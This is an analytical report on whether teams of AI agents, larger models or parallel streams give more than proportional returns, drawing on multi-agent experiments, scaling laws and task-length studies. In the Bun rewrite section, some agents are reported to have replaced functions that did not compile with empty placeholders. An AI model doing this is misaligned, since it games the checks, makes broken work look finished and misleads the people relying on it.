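Suppose one agent's squared error is 1, each message adds 0.05, and the tree again has groups of five with ρ = 0.2. With 125 agents the error is 0.062, and with 3,125 it is 0.022. No number of agents can reduce it below 0.016. If each agent's error instead started below 0.016, adding levels would increase it.

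Once a tree is near its floor, the remaining options are longer reports, larger groups or agents that share fewer errors. Longer reports leave less of the budget for agents. For yes-or-no tasks, Liu and colleagues prove that if the group size stays fixed and accuracy has not yet levelled off, the best report length never falls as the budget grows.

### Yes-or-no questions

The agents vote on yes-or-no questions, and a large tree either strengthens a weak signal or loses it completely. Liu and colleagues measure an agent's advantage over guessing as twice its accuracy minus one, so a coin toss scores 0 and a perfect agent scores 1. An agent that is right 52.5 percent of the time has an advantage of 0.05.

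A majority vote among five independent agents multiplies a small advantage by 1.875. In the model, all five agents cast the same vote on a fraction ρ of the questions, and voting adds nothing there. If coordinators also misread a fraction ε of the votes, only 1 − 2ε of the advantage survives. Each level of the tree therefore multiplies a small advantage by

α = (1 − 2ε) × (ρ + (1 − ρ) × 1.875)

If α is above 1, the advantage grows at each level until it plateaus. If α is 1 or less, the advantage shrinks toward zero, and a large enough tree is no better than a coin toss. The table applies the model to agents that are right 52.5 percent of the time, with ρ = 0.2.

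| Levels | Agents | Accuracy with 5% of votes misread | Accuracy with 25% of votes misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| 3 | 125 | 58.9% | 51.5% |
| 5 | 3,125 | 69.8% | 51.1% |
| 8 | 390,625 | 93.8% | 50.7% |
| No limit | No limit | 98.6% | 50% |

Here α is 1.53 when coordinators misread 5 percent of the votes and 0.85 when they misread 25 percent. Growth turns to decline at about 21 percent. This threshold is sharp only for very deep trees. With a few levels, the two sides of the threshold differ much less.

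A group that strengthens the signal can still lose to one stronger agent. While the group's advantage is small, it grows as N^s, where s = log α / log b. If a single agent's advantage grows as x^β, the group needs s to be greater than β to win. In the successful case above, s is 0.26. At β = 0.4, groups of five could not win even with independent errors and perfect messages, because α would have to exceed 1.90 and its maximum is 1.875.

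Liu and colleagues prove that s cannot exceed 0.5 for any group size. Ten times as many agents can therefore multiply a small advantage by at most 3.2. The enormous gains in the jury theorem example came later, when the majority was already right nearly every time and the remaining errors became extremely rare.

### What the model leaves out

Liu and colleagues tested their predictions only in simulations, using groups of five in which coordinators misread a fifth of the votes and each agent started with an advantage of 0.05. The results closely matched the formula, with growth turning into decline at about ρ = 0.24. Because the simulated agents followed the model's own assumptions, this checks the mathematics but not whether real agents behave that way. The researchers also cite published experiments with real agent systems that fit the general pattern, but did not estimate β, ρ or the loss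 of information for any real team.

The model also treats agents as interchangeable. They all work on the same question, and the coordinator can only average their estimates or count their votes. Real teams may have specialists, private information or tools. If ten agents are asked whether a contract allows early termination, and only one has read the relevant clause, a vote could easily go against that agent. A coordinator who asked for reasons would see that the clause settles the question. If a verifier can check the answers, only one agent needs to be right. Liu and colleagues suggest that such methods could enter the model as a lower ρ or better communication, but someone would have to measure those effects for each system.

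The formulas are therefore most useful for groups that pool similar opinions, and the correlations measured in such groups are discouraging. For copies of one model making numerical estimates, Fortuna and Bertalanič found values of ρ from 0.70 to 0.95. Even with the tree's favourable assumption about distant agents, groups of five would have a t of 0.17 at the lowest correlation and 0.03 at the highest. Their mixed team had a correlation of 0.61, which gives a t of about 0.23. Averaging would beat one stronger agent only if β were below these values, meaning that extra thinking improved that agent very slowly. The study did not measure β.

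## Experiments with teams of AI agents on equal budgets

A team of agents can do more than vote or average. Its members can divide a task, look things up, check each other's work and pass on what they find. The threshold formula in the previous section covers none of this, so researchers have to compare teams with single agents by running both on the same tasks.

Comparing a team with a single agent is fair only if both have the same total budget. If five agents use 20,000 tokens each, the single agent should get 100,000, which it can use for longer reasoning or for five separate attempts.

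Anthropic's 2025 research system is a well-known example of unequal budgets. A lead agent divided a question among subagents, which searched in parallel, and then combined their findings. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) cites Anthropic's figure that the system used 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. A single agent also uses more tokens than a chat, so the difference between the system and a single agent is smaller. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself argued that much of the advantage of such teams comes from extra computing.

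Researchers also disagree about what to count toward the budget. If three agents each read the same 30,000-token report, they read 90,000 tokens in total, but a budget that covers only reasoning excludes those tokens. A shared upper limit also does not ensure that both sides use the same amount, because one may stop well short of it.

### Gains and losses on different tasks

Kim and colleagues, most of them at Google, tested 260 combinations of model, task and way of organising the agents. They used nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from small ones such as GPT-5 nano to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On each task, all the agents had the same tools and instructions.

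The experiments compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, three agents work separately, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. A centralised team has a coordinator that assigns work to three agents and checks what they return. In a decentralised team, three agents debate as equals. A hybrid team has a coordinator but also lets the agents talk to each other.

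The table shows the average success rate across models on five of the six benchmarks.

| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% (centralised) | 55% (independent) |
| Office software | 63% | 66% (decentralised) | 56% (independent) |
| Web research | 32% | 35% (decentralised) | 21% (independent) |
| Software bugs | 52% | 51% (hybrid) | 44% (independent) |
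| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | 35% (hybrid) | 17% (independent) |

On the sixth benchmark, a set of command-line tasks, single agents succeeded 34 percent of the time, independent teams 35 percent and centralised teams 28 percent. The two software benchmarks had only 20 tasks each, so small differences there mean little.

Financial questions are well suited to being divided among agents. One agent can read company filings while another follows regulatory news and a third looks at operations, and the coordinator combines their findings. Single agents tended to pursue one line of search at a time and gather too little information.

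The Minecraft tasks often take only a few steps, and each step depends on the one before. In one example, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the ingredients into place and crafted the item. A centralised team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Only the crafting job was necessary, because looking up the recipe took one step and every agent could already see the inventory.

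Kim and colleagues describe the budgets as matched, with a mean of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, but some of their other figures don't fit this. Single agents took 7 turns on average, independent teams 11, decentralised teams 26, centralised teams 28 and hybrid teams 44. Single agents and centralised teams had almost the same overall success rate, but single agents had about three times as many successes per token, so the centralised teams must have used about three times as many tokens.

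The teams' losses are therefore more convincing than their gains. Teams did worse at crafting even though they took more turns. In financial analysis, a single agent with three times as many tokens might have closed part of the gap. Teams whose agents exchanged no messages still got about 20 of the 28 extra points, which suggests that much of the benefit came from searching more widely.

Kim and colleagues conclude that teams rarely help once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 percent of the time. The rule held in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark in the two software sets. But on office tasks, decentralised teams did better than single agents, which already scored 63 percent. The statistical evidence for the rule is also weak, because it rests on one regression term that is no longer significant (p = 0.105) once the analysis accounts for correlation between results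 on the same benchmark.

Later tests on web research fit the general pattern. Gemini 3.0 Pro rose from 36 percent alone to 50 percent in its best team, while GPT-5.2 rose only from 45 to 48 percent. The regression had correctly predicted the best organisation for 87 percent of the combinations held back from the original data, but for each of the three newer models in these tests, it wrongly predicted that hybrid teams would do best.

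### How errors spread

Kim and colleagues also used the agents' transcripts to estimate how much extra work errors cause as they pass through a system. With a single agent set at 1, the estimate was 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralised ones, 5.1 for hybrids and 4.4 for centralised ones. The difference in failure rates was much smaller, with independent teams failing on 63 percent of tasks on average and single agents on 53 percent. The measure also did not predict success once the regression included the other features of each system.

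The types of error varied with how the agents were organised. Single agents overlooked facts they had already established 16 to 25 percent of the time, and independent teams did so 24 percent of the time. With a coordinator checking the work, the rate fell to 8 percent. Hybrid teams, which had more ways to communicate, misread messages, duplicated assignments or lost track of shared information 12 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for centralised teams.

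In web research, for each of the three developers, a team with a weaker coordinator and stronger workers scored 2 to 5 points higher than one with the roles reversed. But the centralised teams that mixed models scored about 13 points lower on average than teams made up only of the stronger model.

### Equal limits on thinking

Tran and Kiela, at Stanford University, matched budgets more directly by limiting the reasoning tokens each system could use. They tested a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro on two sets of multi-hop questions. Answering such a question requires several facts in sequence. For example, a system asked where a museum's architect was born must first identify the architect.

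They expected single agents to do well because of a result from information theory called the data processing inequality. Let Y be the right answer, C everything a single agent can see, and M the messages that a team produces from C. If I measures how much one thing reveals about another, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Messages that summarize C cannot contain more evidence than C itself, so an agent that uses all of C perfectly does at least as well as one that sees only the messages.

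Teams could still help in practice, because real models use their context imperfectly. The inequality also applies only when the messages contain nothing from outside C. If agents look up new documents, as they did in the financial tasks, a team may gather information that a single agent never finds.

Tran and Kiela tried five team designs, three of which appear in the table. In the sequential design, each agent handles one step and passes its result to the next. In the debate design, two agents answer separately and then criticise each other's answers. In the third design, several agents answer separately and a judge chooses among their answers. The figures in the table are averages over the four models and both sets of questions.

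| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate | Separate answers and a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

Tran and Kiela set aside the results at 100 tokens because that is too little for useful reasoning. At every higher limit, the single agent was either the best system or statistically indistinguishable from it. At 10,000 tokens, teams that debated or answered separately had nearly caught up, so the single agent's advantage was clear only at moderate budgets. A team divides its budget among its members, and at lower limits they may not have enough tokens to finish their reasoning.

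The systems did not have to use their whole budget. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash working alone showed an average of 217 to 286 tokens of reasoning, depending on whether each system's answer was right, while the sequential team showed 483 to 565. The budget also excluded the tokens that agents used to read each other's messages. Both facts favoured the team, so its lower accuracy is stronger evidence against the team than the equal budgets suggest.

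Teams and single agents made different mistakes. On the harder set of questions with the 1,000-token limit, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 389 of 1,175 correctly alone and 337 as a sequential team. The single agent was right on 124 questions that the team missed, and the reverse was true of 72. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other possible answers, which sometimes helped, but it also tended to drift from the question. In 23 of the 124 questions that only the single agent got right, the team had written down the right answer in its reasoning and then given a different one. A verifier that could pick the right answer whenever either system had found it would have raised accuracy from the single agent's 33 percent to 39 percent.

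### When a team recovers

In a further experiment, Tran and Kiela gave Qwen3-30B a limit of 1,000 thinking tokens and made its input harder to use by replacing part of it with mask symbols or random words. The single agent did better than the sequential team when 30 percent of the input was replaced. The two were close at 50 percent, and the team did better at 70 percent.

Other kinds of damage to the input helped the team less. The single agent kept a small lead when the researchers deleted 70 percent of the text, and it also stayed ahead when they added irrelevant sentences on the same topic. Working in steps seems to help most when an agent has trouble telling useful information from misleading information.

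Few real documents have 70 percent of their words replaced. But an agent on a long project may have a transcript full of failed attempts and outdated results, which could cause similar confusion. The experiment did not test such transcripts or agents that use tools.

### A team that keeps partial progress

Teams have a better opportunity with software that has formal proofs, because a proof can be divided and a computer can check every piece. *WybeCoder* (Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes programs together with proofs that they work. One agent writes the program, and the system turns whatever remains to be proved into separate goals for agents working in parallel. If an agent finds its goal unprovable, it can ask for a change to the program, and the team keeps the proofs that still apply.

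Gloeckle and colleagues tested how many model calls one run can use before dividing them between two separate runs works better. With GPT-5 on the Clever benchmark, one team did better than two separate teams up to about 1,200 calls. For a sequential agent, which repeatedly revises its program after seeing the errors, two separate runs became better at only 22 calls. A fresh start often helps a stuck agent, but a team that starts again loses the proofs it has finished.

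These figures compare each system with a second copy of itself. They show that a team can keep making good use of a large budget, but not that it outperforms separate agents on the same budget. The table compares teams with separate agents directly. The "separate" columns give the share of problems solved by at least one of 16 sequential agents.

| Model | Verina, separate | Verina, team | Clever, separate | Clever, team |
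|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64.6% | 57.7% | 53.8% | 46.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.6% | 57.7% | 32.8% | 34.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 63.3% | 51.9% | 59.6% | 41.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 74.1% | 66.7% | 62.1% | 57.8% |

The separate agents did better with three of the four models, although they could make only 512 calls per problem and the team could make 1,024. The budgets are only roughly comparable, because these are upper limits and calls can differ in length. Because the verifier was reliable, the separate agents needed only one success in 16.

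The team's most impressive result was a verified version of Heapsort, a sorting algorithm whose proof is difficult to write by hand. Producing it took 357 agents, all running Claude 4.5 Opus. The models had failed when asked to produce the whole program, so the researchers made the most important division of the work themselves, splitting the program into three routines and specifying what each had to do. With similar help, the system completed only two of the three routines for each of two other sorting algorithms, Quicksort and Mergesort.

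### Finishing sooner

A team that is no more accurate than a single agent may still be worth using if it finishes sooner. The turn counts in Kim and colleagues' study show roughly how much time their teams could save. Suppose all turns take equally long and no agent has to wait. An independent team of three, which uses 11.4 turns in total, then finishes in the time of 3.8 turns, about half the single agent's 7.2. A decentralised team takes as long as 8.7 turns. A centralised team, with four agents including the coordinator, takes as long as 6.9, and longer in practice because the coordinator and workers have to wait for each other. Only the independent teams, which had the lowest success rate, could clearly have saved time.

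People designed the arrangements these teams followed, and nobody had trained the models specifically to work in them. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, instead trained its Kimi K2.5 model to split tasks and direct a "swarm" of subagents working in parallel. *SwarmBench* (2026) compares models at directing such swarms. It separately measures the average number of subagents running at once and how much time parallel work saves.

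Kimi K2.5 kept the most subagents running, but it saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Subagents save little time if they wait for each other or repeat work. The measure may also overstate the time saved, because it compares the swarm's time with the time its own subtasks would take one after another. If two subagents run the same search, both searches count toward that total, although a single agent would have needed only one.

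A larger team can also be more expensive without being faster or more accurate. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) examined teams building software applications and found that the average number of tokens per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger teams. The total number of tokens kept rising as teams grew. For example, if four agents used 100,000 tokens each and eight used 80,000 each, the total would rise from 400,000 to 640,000. The larger team is worth the extra cost only if the application is better or ready sooner.

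### Rewriting Bun

One of the largest team projects of 2026 was a rewrite of Bun, a program that runs and packages JavaScript code. In May, its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude agents to translate it from Zig into Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the original had 535,496 lines of code and that the port took 11 days, with 64 agents working at once for parts of it. He estimates that a small team of engineers would have needed a year. He used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 and had an interest in its success, because its developer, Anthropic, owns Bun and employs him.

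The project was unusually easy to divide and check. The original had 1,448 files, and the agents could see from each file what its translation had to do. The plan was known, as it was for the million-step puzzle described earlier. A compiler found errors automatically, and Bun already had tests with about a million checks, written in a language that did not depend on Zig or Rust. When the first full attempt at compiling produced about 16,000 errors, the system grouped them by part of the program and divided them among the agents.

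One agent wrote each piece of code, at least two others looked for mistakes in it, and another then made the corrections. The reviewers saw the changes but not the writer's reasoning. Sumner separated writing from reviewing because he thinks an agent that has written code is biased towards getting it accepted, as human programmers can be. A single agent could get the same benefit by reviewing its own work in a fresh context, though it would take longer.

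Sumner did much of the coordination. He spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude before any agent wrote code. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* also lists this step first when describing his method. He read the resulting guides and tried the process on three files. For most of the 11 days, he watched the agents' output and changed their instructions when something went wrong.

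Within minutes of the start of the full run, agents that shared a copy of the code began to interfere with each other's unfinished work. Later, some replaced functions that did not compile with empty placeholders. Sumner dealt with both problems by giving the agents stricter rules. To speed up the work, he also split the agents into four groups of 16, each with its own copy of the code. Some of Bun's tests were so demanding that he limited the memory and processor time they could use, but the machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

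Two days after the first full run on Bun's test servers, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. The port eventually passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor that Bun tests. Sumner says that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, has used the Rust version since June 17. Willison (2026) found support for this in his own copy of Claude Code, which contained a Bun version number newer than any public release.

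If 64 agents had worked on the port without a break for 11 days, they would have worked about 17,000 hours, while four engineers work roughly 7,000 hours in a year. The real total was probably well below 17,000, because activity rose and fell, but the project clearly saved more calendar time than labour.

There was no single-agent comparison, so it is unknown whether one agent with the same total budget would have written better or worse code. One agent working at the same speed would need almost two years to do 17,000 hours of work, so parallel work may have been the only practical way to finish quickly.

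### Returns to adding agents

None of these experiments found superlinear returns in the share of tasks completed. Kim and colleagues' largest average gain was in financial analysis, where centralised teams succeeded 1.8 times as often as single agents. Such teams took 3.8 times as many turns on average across tasks, which implies that success grew as turns to the power of about 0.44. Google's models gained more from a centralised team, with success rising from 28 to 74 percent, but that implies an exponent of about 0.7, which is also below 1.

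Overhead, measured in turns, did grow faster than the number of agents. In the formula Kim and colleagues fitted to their results, going from two agents to four multiplies the number of turns by about 2.8. The estimate covers only one to four agents and does not separate the effect of team size from that of organisation. In a separate test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best in teams of seven, while the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked at a smaller size in decentralised teams.

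Gloeckle and colleagues report that their systems kept solving more problems as the number of calls grew over several orders of magnitude. This growth is also sublinear, because a success rate that starts at 10 percent can rise at most tenfold, even if the number of calls rises a hundredfold. A measure without a ceiling, such as the size of the largest project a team can finish, could scale differently. The Bun port shows that a team can finish a very large project, but estimating a scaling exponent would require results at more than one budget.

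## Whether a single larger system gains more than in proportion

The budget for a team of agents could instead pay for one larger system. Researchers have measured the returns to size over a much wider range of budgets than the returns to using teams. A language model's loss measures how poorly it predicts the next token. Loss falls so regularly as models grow that simple formulas, called neural scaling laws, describe it well.

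### What ten times the computing buys

Chen, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Parallel Scaling Law for Language Models*, start from a well-known formula that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

loss = (A / N)^α + E

N is the number of parameters, and researchers estimate the constants A, α and E from experiments. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because the preceding text never fully determines the next word. If developers increase parameters and training data together, the rest of the loss also falls as a power of the total training compute.

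According to the estimate in the first section, halving the error takes about 90 times as much computing, which implies an exponent of 0.15. Toby Ord's figure of a million times as much implies an exponent of 0.05.

| Increase in training compute | Error left at exponent 0.15 | Error left at exponent 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 70% | 89% |
| 100 times | 49% | 79% |
| 1,000 times | 35% | 71% |
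| 1,000,000 times | 12% | 50% |

Ten times as much computing therefore removes between a tenth and a third of the error. The two estimates may differ partly because they count different things as error. If E makes up most of a model's loss, halving the rest barely changes the total.

### From fewer errors to longer tasks

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that small gains in accuracy can hide large gains in usefulness. Suppose a task consists of many steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and a single error ruins the result. Half of all runs then survive

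ln 0.5 / ln p

steps. That is 69 steps at 99 percent accuracy, 693 at 99.9 percent and 6,931 at 99.99 percent. On a test of single steps, the second improvement is worth only 0.09 points, but it makes the achievable task ten times as long.

Task length grows much faster than accuracy, but that does not mean it grows faster than computing. The formula gives a length of roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. If errors per step follow the scaling law with an exponent of 0.15, ten times the computing allows tasks 1.4 times as long. Going from 69 steps to 693 would take about three million times the computing.

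Returns can be superlinear when output is the number of successes on tasks of a fixed length, as the first section's example of fully correct answers showed. Under the same scaling law, returns are superlinear only while the model averages more than about 6.5 errors per task and so succeeds less than 0.2 percent of the time. A user then needs a reliable verifier to find the rare successes.

The value to a user can also jump, but only once for each job. If a company will hand over a 100-step job only when at least 90 percent of runs succeed, a model with 99.8 percent accuracy per step is useless for that job, because it completes the job 82 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent, the model completes it 90.5 percent of the time and can take over the whole job.

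The length of tasks that AI models can complete has grown much faster than the scaling law for prediction error would suggest. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR measured a task's length by how long it takes a person, and found that the length of task models complete half the time had doubled about every 207 days. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, task length grew roughly as the square root of compute. That is still less than in proportion, but the exponent is more than three times the one for prediction error. Developers may have achieved this by training models to use tools and to reason for longer, as well as by making them larger.

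The exponent is sensitive to both growth rates. It would exceed 1 if task length doubled in less than 3.6 months. At METR's original rate, it would be close to 1 if the calculation counted only growth in physical computing and not the roughly threefold annual gain from better algorithms, but that would attribute the effect of better algorithms to larger size.

### Larger models on long, simple tasks

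Sinha and colleagues tested how long models can carry out a plan they already have. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to many short words. In each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning.

Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But by turn 15, the best open model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had a correct total in fewer than half of its runs. This means its accuracy averaged about 95.5 percent per turn, well below its accuracy on the first turn. Larger models stayed accurate for considerably more turns than smaller ones, even though the small models had all the knowledge the task required. The researchers saw no sign of diminishing returns to size, but they tested at most four sizes from any one developer and did not fit a scaling law.

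Majority voting over parallel attempts, a simple form of scaling out, also did not reproduce the gains from larger models.

Accuracy also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with correct ones or with a chosen share of wrong ones. With a correct history, models of more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100. When the history contained errors, they made more errors, and greater size did not prevent this. Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem, and removing the earlier turns helped the others.

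A final test measured how many steps of addition a model could do in a single turn and still be right at least 80 percent of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would have been right on 99.99 percent of steps and Gemini on 99.81 percent, so a test of single steps would hardly distinguish them. These are 2025 models, and the task is artificially simple. A program could do it perfectly, and the additions could also be split up and done in parallel.

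### Whether the failure rate is constant

The formula for task length assumes that every step is equally likely to fail. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's results, proposing that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a person would need for the task. Every agent then has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a half-life of one hour would succeed on 25 percent of two-hour tasks.

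Ord's model therefore predicts that an agent will be highly reliable only on much shorter tasks. The length of task it completes 99 percent of the time would be only about a seventieth of its half-life, the length at which it succeeds half the time. For 80 percent reliability, the model predicts about a third of the half-life, but METR found that the actual lengths were four to six times shorter than those at 50 percent.

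In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, changed his mind. A new analysis of METR's data had fitted a more flexible curve, which can be written as

chance of success = 0.5^((t / T)^w)

where t is the length of the task and T is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. At w = 1, the failure rate is constant. If w is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. The estimates were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The table shows what those values imply.

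| Length of task, relative to T | Constant rate (w = 1) | AI agents (w = 0.6) | People (w = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hundredth | 99% | 96% | 88% |
| One tenth | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Ten times | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

On this curve, an agent that completes eight-hour tasks half the time would reach 99 percent reliability only on tasks of about 25 seconds, compared with seven minutes if its failure rate were constant. But Ord warns that other curves fit the data about as well and give very different results for short tasks. On METR's own curve, the task length at 99 percent reliability is about 20 times as long as on this one.

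A falling failure rate may not mean that agents become more reliable as they work. Suppose an agent has a constant failure rate on each task, but its chance of success halves every 10 minutes on half the tasks of each length and every 1,000 minutes on the other half. It would complete 47 percent of 100-minute tasks and 44 percent of 200-minute ones. If the failure rate were the same for all tasks, a 47 percent success rate at 100 minutes would fall to 22 percent at 200. The actual drop is smaller because the agent already fails most of the hard tasks at 100 minutes and still completes most of the easy ones at 200.

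*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that curves like METR's cannot separate these explanations, and uses repeated runs to try to tell them apart. If the failure rate is constant within each task, succeeding twice on a task of a given length should be exactly as likely as succeeding once on a task twice as long. If the failure rate falls during a task, succeeding twice on the shorter task should be less likely.

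Zhao found no clear evidence of falling failure rates in METR's data. In the older of two data releases, results for all five of the most capable models suggested that the rate rises. The newer release was less clear, and none of its ten leading models showed a clear rise when the analysis used only tasks that people had been timed on. The method also assumes that a ten-minute task is like the first ten minutes of a longer one. If longer tasks are harder in other ways, that could also make the failure rate appear to rise. Zhao states in the preprint that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and wrote the code.

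Tests that build longer tasks out of shorter ones avoid part of this problem. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) had 19 models repair and run requests to simulated web services. The models passed 93 percent of single subtasks and 74 percent of chains of 20 subtasks, not counting chains that no model passed. If the subtasks had failed independently, the models would have passed about 41 percent of the chains.

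One likely reason is that the chains contained fewer essential steps than their length suggests. The subtasks depended on each other only occasionally, and a typical successful run used 14 calls. Also, 77 percent of the failed runs had made all the right changes and went wrong only when reporting the answer. Multiplying the success rates of 20 subtasks counts the risk of misreporting an answer 20 times, but a chain requires only one final answer.

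Failures can also come in clusters. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model got stuck in a loop in some runs and rarely recovered. These breakdowns were not clearly related to how full the model's context was. The survey concludes that assuming errors are independent is a useful baseline, but not an established law.

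Agents can also complete longer tasks by correcting their errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) models an agent that can recover after a mistake and finds that its chance of completing a long task depends mainly on how often it detects and corrects errors. An agent that errs on 1 percent of steps but corrects nine in ten of those errors in time can complete ten times as many steps as one that errs equally often and corrects none. Teaching an agent to do this may cost a developer much less than reducing its original error rate tenfold.

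### Parallel streams inside one model

A model can also do more computing without more parameters. Chen and colleagues ran several streams of the same model in parallel on each input. Each stream started with a different learned prefix, and a small network combined their predictions. The streams trained together, so they could learn to complement each other, unlike separate copies that vote after they have finished.

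The researchers trained models with up to 4.4 billion parameters and eight streams. The loss fell as if the number of parameters had been multiplied by

1 + c × ln P

where P is the number of streams and c was 0.39 for computer code and 0.33 for general text. Eight streams were therefore worth about 1.8 times as many parameters on code and 1.7 times on text. If the formula held that far, tripling the effective size on code would take about 170 streams.

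Running eight parallel streams takes about eight times the arithmetic per token, and a model with eight times the parameters would make better use of that arithmetic. However, the streams all share the same weights, which the chip needs to fetch only once. For a model with 1.6 billion parameters that handled one request at a time, using streams added 1/22 as much memory and 1/6 as much latency as adding parameters to reach the same quality. The latency advantage shrinks when a provider already fills its chips with large batches.

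The gain on tasks could be larger than one would expect from the loss. On programming tests, the 1.6-billion-parameter model with eight streams scored 39.1 percent, almost the same as the 4.4-billion-parameter model with one stream. On general tests, the eight-stream model scored slightly higher than a 2.8-billion-parameter model. Chen and colleagues suggest that parameters mainly help a model remember, while more computation helps it reason.

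Their theory also accounts for errors that streams share. Running several streams is equivalent to multiplying the parameter count by the effective number of independent streams, calculated with the formula from the section on voting, raised to the power 1/α. With α at about 0.2, eight streams are worth only 1.13 independent ones. This implies a correlation of about 0.87 between their errors, so even streams that train together make most of the same errors.

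A later test supports the general shape of the curve, but only for one doubling beyond the fitted data. *EvoDuet* (2026) reports that a similar formula, fitted to results with up to four streams, predicted the loss with eight almost perfectly. That formula equates eight streams with 2.2 times the parameters, while the earlier one gave 1.8, so a good fit does not establish how many parameters the streams are equivalent to.

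### The argument from brains

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued from human evolution that returns to greater intelligence may be steep. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, but humans have built cities and travelled to the Moon. Large brains use a lot of energy and make birth dangerous. Since evolution kept enlarging them for millions of years, the benefits of a larger brain must have continued to outweigh these disadvantages.

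Comparing humans with chimpanzees cannot give a scaling exponent. There are about eight billion people and at most about 300,000 chimpanzees, so if success means population, a brain three times as large made humans about 27,000 times as successful, an exponent of more than 9. But 12,000 years ago there were only a few million people, and their brains were the same size as ours. If there were a million chimpanzees then, the exponent would have been between 1 and 2. Most of the population growth since then came from something other than brain size.

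Brains also differ in more than size. Elephants have brains about three times as heavy as ours. *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), an essay defending general intelligence as a useful concept, points to the number of neurons, how well they are connected and how long an animal has to learn. It puts the correlation between brain size and intelligence among people at about 0.2, so size accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation in scores.

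Other critics give culture most of the credit. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky on the subject, argued that the decisive change was the ability to share and accumulate what others had learned. One useful test is a small, isolated group such as the people of North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal, who probably number no more than a few hundred and have had very little contact with outsiders. They have not had an industrial revolution, which supports Hanson's view that human brains alone do not produce rapid progress. But they have a language and make bows and canoes, which no group of chimpanzees does, so a substantial advantage over chimpanzees does not require a large population.

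In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that people survive mainly through skills learned from their group. European explorers starved in places where local bands with similar brains lived well. This is good evidence that culture matters when brains are equal. It does not show that brains are unimportant, since chimpanzees raised in human homes have learned very little of human culture. Isolated bands cannot show what people would achieve without any culture, because they still have that of their ancestors.

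Paul Christiano makes a different objection. Evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, and hardly at all for the ability to develop technology. A modest change in what was selected for could therefore produce a sudden gain that had been available all along. AI developers try to make every system useful, so they should find such gains earlier and progress should be smoother. Members of isolated bands can learn mathematics that nothing in their ancestors' lives required, which partly supports this argument. But it also supports Yudkowsky's, since it means that an enlarged brain can acquire powerful abilities that were never selected for.

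The replies are strongest against the claim that a threefold increase in brain size produced the whole difference. A better explanation is that a brain needs certain abilities to absorb culture, and culture then multiplies what those abilities can achieve. AI systems already learn from much of human writing, so they may not get the same boost from gaining the ability to absorb it. They could get another boost if they became much better at producing new knowledge.

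Returns also depend on how far a general improvement carries over to other tasks. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, an essay its author describes as exploratory, contrasts two possibilities. If a single general method works for most problems, improving it helps everywhere, and returns can be steep. If intelligence is a collection of narrow skills, each one needs separate improvement and returns fall quickly. The human brain offers evidence for both. Damage to one region can leave a person unable to recognise faces but still able to recognise objects, which suggests specialised parts. But in people born blind, the visual region learns to process Braille, which suggests a more general learning method.

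### Chollet's bound

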